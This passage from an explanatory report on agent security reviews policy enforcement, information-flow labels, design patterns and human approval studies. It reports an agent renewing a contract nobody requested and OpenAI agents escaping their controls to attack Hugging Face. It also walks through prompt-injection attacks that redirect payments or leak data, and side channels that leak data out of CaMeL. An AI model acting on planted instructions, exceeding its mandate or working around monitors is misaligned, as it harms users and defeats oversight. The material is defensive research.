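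Meng and colleagues tested enforcement without relying on a model to fall for an attack. They wrote scripts that directly attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for software projects, such as deleting projects or stealing access tokens. The policy let the agent read and write only issues, which are project discussions. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks and made pages load 7% to 15% slower. The test shows that CELLMATE enforced this policy even against an agent entirely under an attacker's control. But the agent could still have posted confidential information in an issue, because the policy allowed it to comment.

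Some websites also exchange data over a continuous connection called a WebSocket, often in formats that only the site's own software can interpret. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages. If a site's list omits an action or describes it wrongly, the user is no better protected than before.

The extension is a compromise. Other browser extensions could interfere with it. A network filter outside the browser would be harder to get around but give coarser control, and it might block unrelated traffic. Building the check into the browser would enforce it most strongly, but either browser makers would have to support it or companies would have to maintain their own version of the browser.

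### Could a capable agent break out?

Like other software, a monitor has flaws, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one and escape, whether or not an attacker prompted it to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped this way in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls".

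*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident showed incomplete mediation. The restrictions didn't cover every route the agents could take, so their failure doesn't prove that containment is impossible. The paper adds that people can analyse an explicit policy and tighten it without losing earlier prohibitions, as long as enforcement works.

This is a fair account of the incident, but it only partly answers the objection. As the paper concedes, complete mediation is hard when an agent can reach large, general-purpose services. Each service may offer a way around the checks that nobody considered, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. An operating system has millions of lines of code, so a company that relies on a sandbox alone depends on the agent not finding an exploitable flaw in that code.

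Relying on a monitor is much safer when it is small and has only one job. For example, if a payment gateway runs on a separate machine, an agent that escapes its sandbox still needs the gateway to approve any payment. The gateway may need only a few hundred lines of code, which people can check thoroughly. An agent is therefore more likely to get around its monitor if it runs arbitrary programs on shared systems than if it acts only through a few narrow tools.

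## Who writes the access rules when the task is open-ended?

A monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, including a bad one. If an agent has a narrow job, a developer or administrator can write a good policy in advance. A general assistant needs different rules for each task, and since nobody has time to write them by hand, a language model has to draft them. Models are not yet reliable at this. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) found that two leading models wrote a fully correct policy only about a third of the time on a difficult test.

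The developer is the obvious person to write a phone app's access rules, because the app's purpose is fixed and the developer knows which permissions it needs. An agent's purpose comes from the user's latest instruction and may change with the next one.

### One issue, two requests

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent on GitLab. The user is logged in and types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Without a policy, the agent could do anything on the site that the user can. The smallest set of permissions that covers the task is:

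```
allow   open issue 745
allow   write in the comment box of issue 745
refuse  everything else in GitLab and in the browser session
```

Even this short policy depends on how its writer interprets the user's message. GitLab numbers issues separately in each project, so someone has to work out which issue 745 the user means. A colleague who got the same message might also close the issue, which this policy forbids.

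Next, the user types "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent no longer has any reason to comment, so the new policy should remove that permission. If the discussion refers to a second issue, the policy may also have to let the agent open that one.

By this time the agent has opened the issue, so its context includes text from anyone who has commented on it. A comment such as "the details are on the access token page" could mislead a model that used this whole context to write the new policy.

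The system could instead erase the agent's context and derive a policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent loses everything it learned during the first task. The system could also keep the agent's context and give the policy writer only the user's messages. This works for "summarize issue 745" but not for "now summarize the one it depends on", because the second issue's number appears only in the untrusted discussion.

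### Fixed rules and rules for one task

An administrator can write one policy for all tasks. Colleagues can review it before anyone uses it, and no planted text can change it. A mistake affects every task until someone notices, but one correction then fixes them all. The main weakness is that the policy is the same for every task. If some tasks require sending mail, the policy has to allow it in all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that static, hand-written policies quickly become inadequate because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. They propose software that automatically adjusts data-sharing rules based on how well tasks go and how much private data they expose. The software stores those rules as prompts, however, so a separate firewall with fixed rules has to enforce the hard limits.

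*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the user's list of email addresses. It never receives the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

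In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The model's policy amounts to this:

```
send_email     allow if  sender contains "alice"
                    and  recipient contains "@work.com"
                    and  subject contains "urgent"
delete_email   refuse
```

The model also writes a reason for each rule. The reason for the recipient rule is that the recipient must be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the condition accepts any address containing "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. The condition on the subject line is too strict, since it blocks a reply headed "Re: server down".

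Developers can ask the user to approve a Conseca policy before the agent starts, or save the policy for a later audit. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to confirm that the policy's stated reasons match its conditions. A policy that is too strict may cause the task to fail, while one that is too loose leaves a gap that an attacker can exploit, but only during that task.

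Conseca has two limits that better checking would not remove. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. And because the model writes the policy without seeing untrusted content, it can't predict what a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" will involve.

Progent can handle such requests, because its model may propose changes to the policy as the agent works. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

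1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Progent's solver finds that this widens the policy, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow posts to that name only, and Progent makes this change automatically because it narrows the policy.
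4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the model, it proposes to allow sending mail, and the solver again asks for approval.

In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates widened the policy, so an approver would have had few decisions to make. But while the solver can establish that steps 2 and 4 both add permissions, it can't establish that step 2 serves the user and step 4 serves an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. This is a real risk if a company lets Progent accept every expansion automatically. The paper also notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

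Progent can also combine a company's fixed rules with a policy that a model drafts for one task. It applies the fixed rules first, and the drafted policy can't permit a call they forbid. The wholesale company could forbid payments to unapproved accounts in all tasks and leave the choice of folders to the model.

### From a sentence to Cedar

Some products let an administrator write rules in ordinary English and translate them into a formal language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March. Security and compliance staff can write the rules without touching the agent's code, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them to each request. The formal language is Cedar, which AWS developed for access control. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives this example: "Allow user refund-agent to process refunds when the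 amount is less than $500." Stripped of technical detail, the Cedar version is:

```
permit  refund-agent to process_refund
when    amount < 500
```

Like Progent, Cedar refuses by default and lets prohibitions override permissions.

Software makes the first checks on a translation. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a validator confirms that the policy refers only to tools and inputs that exist. A second program turns the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. It can detect a rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, which no customer can satisfy, or a discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

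The same program can compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The program reports that the new version is more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though an extra condition looks like a tighter rule.

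These checks don't compare the policy with what its author meant, so they can't detect every mistake. If the model translated "less than $500" as `amount < 5000`, the policy would still pass, because it would refer to a real tool, permit some refunds and refuse others. The administrator would have to catch the extra zero herself, either by reading the Cedar code or by first testing the policy in a mode that, according to AWS, only records what the policy would have decided. If she missed it, the wrong limit would apply to every refund the agent made.

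### When do a sentence and a policy agree?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the test of a correct translation. The sentence and the formal policy must agree on every decision, in every state that the system can reach:

```
for every reachable state s and every action a:
    the sentence permits a in s
        if and only if  the policy permits a in s
```

If the policy doesn't match the sentence, it can block legitimate work that the sentence permits or give the agent unapproved access that the sentence rules out.

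A solver can work out what a Cedar policy permits for all possible requests at once. No program can do this for an English sentence, because the sentence leaves some cases open. Suppose the wholesale company tells its agent not to share sensitive data. A translator can't look up a fixed meaning for "sensitive", because what counts as sensitive can depend on who is asking. A packaging supplier's price list is sensitive if a competitor asks for it, but not if the supplier does.

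AWS deals with this by asking policy writers to be precise. In its documentation, it tells them to replace "when the amount is reasonable" with "when the amount is less than $10,000", and to add brackets to conditions like "A or B and C". This works well for amounts. To define "sensitive", the company would have to list the folders or labels it has in mind, which is the hardest part of writing the policy. HKU SPACE's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an extension that lets a policy call a service to detect inappropriate content in free text, but a rule that uses this service again depends on how software interprets words.

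Even concrete words can be ambiguous. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) describe a musician who shares an album through an app and writes that band members may download any track. If the policy's vocabulary only records whether a user is a band member, members of every band in the app can download the album. If it links each album to a band and each band to its members, only the musician's own band can. Both versions are valid Cedar, and no later check can detect that the first is wrong.

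The AutoCedar system has a reviewer approve the policy's vocabulary and then each small condition, shown beside the sentence it came from. It uses the approved conditions to calculate the least the policy may allow and, where the rules are complete, the most. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks that it stays within those bounds. The guarantee is relative to the conditions the reviewer approved, which may differ from what the organisation wanted.

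Translating a task into access rules therefore brings the interpretation of language back into the trusted computing base. Even if the monitor is deterministic, what it enforces depends on how a model interpreted a sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing systems typically leave the translation to a single model call that nobody validates.

This is still better than relying on a model judge, which interprets the rule again for every action, often with an attacker's text in its input. A translator can write the policy beforehand from a trusted person's words alone, so people can read, analyse and tighten it before the agent starts. Anyone who reads Alice's policy can see that the condition on recipients is too loose, whereas a judge that made the same mistake would leave no written condition to correct. Requiring the address to end in "@work.com" would exclude the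 stranger's domain whatever a planted email contained.

### How often are generated policies right?

The measured accuracy of generated policies varies widely, partly because researchers define a correct policy differently. Zhou et al. and Vatsa et al. use a solver to compare what a policy permits with a formal target. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has a model fill in a fixed template and a compiler build the policy from it, then compares the result with an annotation of the original sentence. Wessner's *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) translates help desk requests into rules about who can reach what on a network.

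| Source | What the model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Write Cedar for 375 detailed requirements, in one attempt | GPT-6 Astra 33.6%, Claude Opus 5 30.7% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Write Cedar for 200 requirements, with GPT-6-Luna | 66.0% directly, 89.0% with AutoCedar |
| *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* | Translate 714 sentences | 30–64% match the annotation exactly, 95.7% are faithful to the sentence |
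| Wessner | Translate network access requests | Up to 96.9% in small networks, below 20% for some models in larger ones |

The two figures in the third row describe the same outputs but differ because they use different definitions. In the fourth row, the figures differ because of the size of the system, although one of Wessner's designs reached up to 98.7% in larger networks.

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, over 97% of the policies from both leading models were valid Cedar, so the failures were mostly errors of logic. One requirement is close to the accounts agent's work. Finance managers can make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but the requirement waives this condition for requests from the company's own network. An obvious translation puts the exception in a rule of its own:

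```
correct:  allow pay if  business_hours
                   and  (invoice_approved or on_company_network)

wrong:    allow pay if  business_hours and invoice_approved
          allow pay if  on_company_network
```

The wrong version of the rules lets a manager at the office pay an unapproved invoice at three in the morning. Each rule looks reasonable, and an automatic check could not find a contradiction in either.

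Some of the failures may come from mistakes in the targets, which Zhou and colleagues built with AutoCedar. In its own test, AutoCedar produced a wrong target in 19 of 197 completed cases. A similar error rate here would explain only a small part of the failures.

Those 19 cases also account for every wrong policy among AutoCedar's completed runs. The policies satisfied their targets, but the targets were wrong, and 17 of the targets required access that the correct policy denies. A solver is very good at making a policy match its target, but someone still has to get the target right. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated how well human reviewers do this.

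Specific feedback helps a model correct its own policies. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 42.9% of policies right. When they described the checks it had failed and gave examples of requests its policy decided wrongly, the share rose to 64.0%. Telling it only that it had failed raised the share by two percentage points. A company can't give such specific feedback unless it already has a formal target for the policy.

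### Narrow agents and general assistants

Translation is much easier if the vocabulary stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also created 1,408 scenarios for one fictional organisation, where the only actions were reading, editing, sharing, approving, deleting and managing access. Their small model at first solved 7.8% of the test cases. After training on 1,024 cases from the same organisation, it solved 94.9% (243 of 256), even though the test cases combined the rules in new ways.

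The airline's booking agent is similar because its tools are fixed and its rules are already written down. Code could enforce most of the rules in such policies, and a developer can go through the rest one by one. A model may save the developer some typing, but the company doesn't need a new policy for each customer. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that existing access control may suit agents that resemble limited-purpose applications.

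They designed Conseca for general assistants, and tested it on 20 office tasks such as backing up important files or removing duplicates and emailing a list of them. They also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security problems. An agent that is only sorting mail should not forward anything in response. These are averages over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
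|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The zero was inevitable because every task required the agent to change something, but it still illustrates the main case against strict policies. People give a general assistant jobs they have not broken down into steps, and it is useful because it can find an approach nobody listed. A company that allows only the actions it foresaw loses that flexibility. AWS makes a related point about hard-coded workflows, which remove uncertainty but leave "a traditional application with an LLM interface".

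This argument is strong against one strict policy for all tasks but weaker against policies written for each task, since Conseca completed almost as many tasks as the permissive fixed policy. But the prototype used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a few artificial tasks. The drawbacks would probably be greater when the agent discovers what access it needs only as it reads, because the system must then either refuse new permissions or have someone approve them.

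Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add expert-written rules or user confirmation for risky actions, such as unlocking a door, even for general assistants. The wholesale company could write its payment rules once, because there are few and mistakes are expensive, and let a model draft the other rules for each task.

That division leaves a problem that better-written rules won't solve. Suppose the packaging supplier asks what it charged last year, and the clerk tells the agent to reply. Any workable policy has to let the agent open the price records and email the supplier. If the records also contain a competitor's prices, the agent can send those by mistake without violating the policy.

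## What stops an agent misusing data it is allowed to read?

Information-flow control stops many leaks that don't break any access rules. It labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before the data leaves. It works best when the agent can plan its steps before it reads anything from outside. CaMeL, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind, completed none of the tasks in a 2026 benchmark where the agent can't plan this way.

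Suppose a fraudster has taken over the packaging supplier's mailbox. He asks the wholesale company what it paid last year, and adds an instruction to include other suppliers' prices for comparison. The accounts agent follows it in three steps:

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Is it in the supplier inbox? | Allow |
| Open the price records | Are they in the purchasing folder? | Allow |
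| Send the reply | Is the recipient an approved supplier? | Allow |

Every check gives the right answer, and the competitors' prices leave anyway.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists this kind of failure, in which approved capabilities combine to produce an unintended effect. In its example, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be acceptable, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. The guide also warns that even if each outgoing message is approved, sensitive records the agent has already read may still get out by another permitted route.

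### Eleven attacks on real agents

Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agents and identified the security principles that each one violated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers the same attacks, and its summary gives these totals:

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
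| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

Most attacks violated more than one principle. The paper's descriptions of two attacks include three violations that the summary omits. Counting them would raise the totals to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tampering.

In one case, an attacker hid instructions in a message to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search the user's mail. When the user asked Copilot to summarize the message, it searched for private information and hid it in an ordinary-looking link. The user clicked the link, which sent the data to the attacker. Searching mail and writing links are both normal functions of Copilot.

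The score of eleven out of eleven is less striking than it looks. Johann Rehberger, one of Christodorescu's co-authors, had published ten of the attacks, so they are not a random sample. The category is also broad enough to include an attack in which a coding agent rewrote its own settings file. The problem there was a stranger's text reaching a sensitive file rather than a leaked secret. Still, least privilege was at issue in only six or seven of the attacks, so tighter permissions alone would probably not have prevented several of them.

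### Labels that travel with the data

Access control settles whether an agent may open a file. Information-flow control also restricts where the contents may go afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for agents developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which can list the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which shows whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets a label computed from both:

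```
readers(x + y)  =  readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(x + y)  =  trusted(x) and trusted(y)
```

Only someone who may read both sources may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code makes two checks:

```
send text to R:         allow only if  R ⊆ readers(text)
consequential action:   allow only if  the call and its arguments are trusted
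```

For the fraudster's request, let P be the packaging supplier and Q its competitor. The labels work out like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's instruction to answer P | Anyone | Yes |
| P's email | Staff, P | No |
| P's price record | Staff, P | Yes |
| Q's price record | Staff, Q | Yes |
| Draft 1, from the instruction, the email and P's record | Staff, P | No |
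| Draft 2, from the same sources and Q's record | Staff | No |

The secrecy check lets the agent send draft 1 to P but blocks draft 2, because P is not one of draft 2's permitted readers. The agent can't get around this by paraphrasing Q's prices or hiding them in a code, since the check uses only the labels. The check also works if the agent opened the wrong record by mistake, without any attack.

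The integrity check is harder to use. The agent wrote both drafts after reading P's email, so both are untrusted. If the company treats every outgoing email as a consequential action, the check blocks the honest reply too. Biba's model has the same problem when it lowers the trust level of a whole agent. The solution is to let the clerk's instruction determine that the agent will send an email and to whom, while P's email affects only the text. Something must therefore choose the steps without reading P's email.

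### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answer in a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading its contents.

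CaMeL adds a program and an interpreter to this design, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice:

1. A planner model receives the clerk's request and nothing from the inbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
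3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools and has to answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can refuse it or ask the user.

The program might look like this:

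```
email   = latest_email(sender = "packaging supplier")
amount  = reader("Find the amount due", email, format = number)
account = reader("Find the account number", email, format = account)
pay(account, amount)
```

A planted instruction can't add a line to this program, because the planner wrote the program before the email was opened. But the instruction can make the second model return the fraudster's account number. CaMeL's developers pointed out that Willison's original design doesn't prevent this. In their example, the user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and tampered meeting notes supply the wrong address for him.

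CaMeL's interpreter records that `account` came from an email. The company can therefore forbid payments to any account number that didn't come from its own supplier records. The amount also came from the email, so the company would also want a rule that it must match the purchase order.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' finding that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. That trade-off is reasonable for an agent that handles payments, if its tasks resemble AgentDojo's.

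The developers also found two ways to leak data from CaMeL through side channels, in which an observer learns a secret from how a program behaves. One exploits indirect dependencies. Suppose a program opens a public web page only if a contract contains a penalty clause. The request for the page contains no text from the contract, but the page's owner can tell from it that the clause exists. Each such yes-or-no signal reveals at most one bit, but they add up, and 17 of them are enough to identify any whole-dollar price below $100,000:

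```
2^17 = 131,072 > 100,000
```

In the other leak, the attacker triggers an error, and an observer may learn something from whether the program stops. The developers also discuss a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates.

### FIDES lets the plan change

In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, the model picks each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted.

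If the model needs information from the variable, it can send a query to an isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. A company might let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence a consequential action, because one bit can't contain an instruction. This is sensible for checking whether an email mentions a delivery date, but if the answer determines whether to pay an invoice, a false yes costs the company the full amount.

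With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When both agents were under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. With the checks switched off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. Like CaMeL, FIDES allows some indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues chose not to rule them out because that would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

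### Harder tasks

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it knows what the agent will find. That suits AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all do. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. These are the results for agents running on GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a separate model trained to ignore planted instructions:

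| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |

DRIFT starts from a plan but uses a model to judge departures from it, which is probably why it preserved more of the agent's usefulness.

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main results. This was almost inevitable because the benchmark contains only the type of task CaMeL handles worst, so the zero is a poor estimate of its performance on a normal working day. The researchers also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, though asking is one way in practice to get around a plan that doesn't fit. Meta SecAlign's result is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because the attacks were fixed in advance and the defence failed when Nasr and colleagues adapted their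 attacks to it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did use attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models. Neither benchmark included FIDES, so there is no comparable evidence on whether its more flexible planning helps.

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left unspecified. A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user let outside text determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. For more specific requests, the rate was at most 63.9%. Agents therefore most need protection on the tasks that are hardest to plan in advance.

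### What the labels can't settle

Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced which parts of its output, so the safe assumption is that everything a model writes inherits every label in its input. If the accounts agent has read price records from forty suppliers in one session, only staff may read what it writes next, and it can't reply to any of the suppliers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

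The company could start a new session for each email. Researchers are also working on finer tracking. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then has the model write a new answer from those messages alone, so it needs only their labels. Other proposals measure how much an action changes when one source is removed, or examine the model's internal workings.

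Some legitimate work also requires exceptions. The company might have to send its auditor an extract from a contract, although the contract's label permits only staff to read it. Releasing secret data like this is called declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, which raises the trust level of untrusted data. Both need a rule about who may authorise them, and if the clerk must authorise every request, she may spend all day doing so.

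Endorsement is especially difficult when outside text is meant to determine what the agent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences, because there is no principled account of which of the tasks can be made secure.

Every later label also depends on the first one. If the company keeps all suppliers' prices in one spreadsheet, it could label the whole file for staff only, but then the agent couldn't tell any supplier its own prices. It could label each row instead, but someone would have to keep those labels correct. If a row had the wrong supplier's name on it, the agent could send the prices to that supplier and still pass every later check.

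Correctly labelled content can still be false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but text planted in a calendar entry can still change the schedule that is sent. The boss is allowed to read the calendar, so the secrecy check allows the email. Similarly, the accounts agent could send the finance director a summary saying that the packaging supplier has "confirmed" its new bank details, and she might then enter them herself. CaMeL's developers state explicitly that they don't aim to prevent this kind of harm.

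### Simpler rules

A company can reduce the risk of a leak without labelling its data by limiting which abilities it gives one agent together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to steal its user's data. The accounts agent has all three, and so would most assistants that read and answer mail.

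Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example through human approval. The rule covers more than theft, because deleting a backup or paying an invoice also counts as changing something.

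The accounts agent would have to give up one property:

| What it gives up | How it would work | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders the company trusts | Automatic handling of new suppliers |
| Sensitive data and systems | It answers general questions but can't open company records or make payments | Matching and paying invoices |
| Making changes and communicating externally | It prepares replies and payments, and a clerk sends them | Work without a person present |

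The first option would still fail against the fraudster in the supplier's mailbox, because his emails come from a trusted sender. Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule is easy to apply but cruder than labels, because it would require a clerk's approval for the legitimate reply to P as well as for the leak. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't designed to prevent mistakes. An agent with only trusted input could still open Q's price record by accident and send it to P, a mistake the secrecy check would block. Meta adds that the rule is poorly suited to background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

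Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, so they offer six designs for agents with limited jobs:

| Design | What it forbids | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results never return to the model, which only picks from a fixed list of actions | Anything that requires reading a result and acting on it |
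| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of actions, though they can change what goes into them | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer | Judgements that require reading several documents together |
| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | Planning that depends on the details of that text |
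| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, as in CaMeL | Tasks that need a new program halfway through |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

Context minimisation addresses attacks by the user. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model presents the results.

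The wholesale company could build most of its invoice work on the map-reduce design. An isolated model would read each email and return only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary code would match these to a purchase order and pay the bank account on file. A planted email could then supply at most three wrong values, and the code would reject them unless they matched a real order. A clerk would still have to handle genuine changes to a supplier's bank account.

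## Can human approval and supervision cover what the rules leave open?

Human approval can cover a few important decisions a day, if the approver has time to check facts that the agent didn't supply. Approval is a weak check on routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and 86% approved it.

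This weakness matters because other defences leave their hardest cases to people. Progent needs human approval before it widens a policy, a labelling system needs someone to authorise exceptions, and a clerk has to confirm every genuine change of bank account.

### What phone permissions taught

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 phone users and observations of another 25 as they installed apps. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. About 17% of each group looked at the list. In the observed group, 42% didn't know it existed, and another ten people knew about it but didn't look. Three of those ten said they used to look. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so its appearance told users little about whether an app was dangerous.

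Many users also misunderstood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions about them correctly. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% of people thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it was for calls. The marking was strict, though, and just over half of all answers were at least partly right.

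The lists did help a fifth of the observed users, who could describe a time when they cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing app reviews. That is harder with agents, because a request for approval usually goes to one person and concerns one action that nobody else has reviewed.

### Approving an agent's actions

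Agents ask for permission far more often than apps did. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan describes a goal the user can recognise, while an approval prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them.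 In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A system that learned from those approvals would give the agent standing permission for actions the user had approved only out of fatigue.

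Users could instead set permission rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the first. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions individually. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead by hand.

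Better prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only the next step looks harmless. The researchers gave 80 volunteers four kinds of prompt:

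| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
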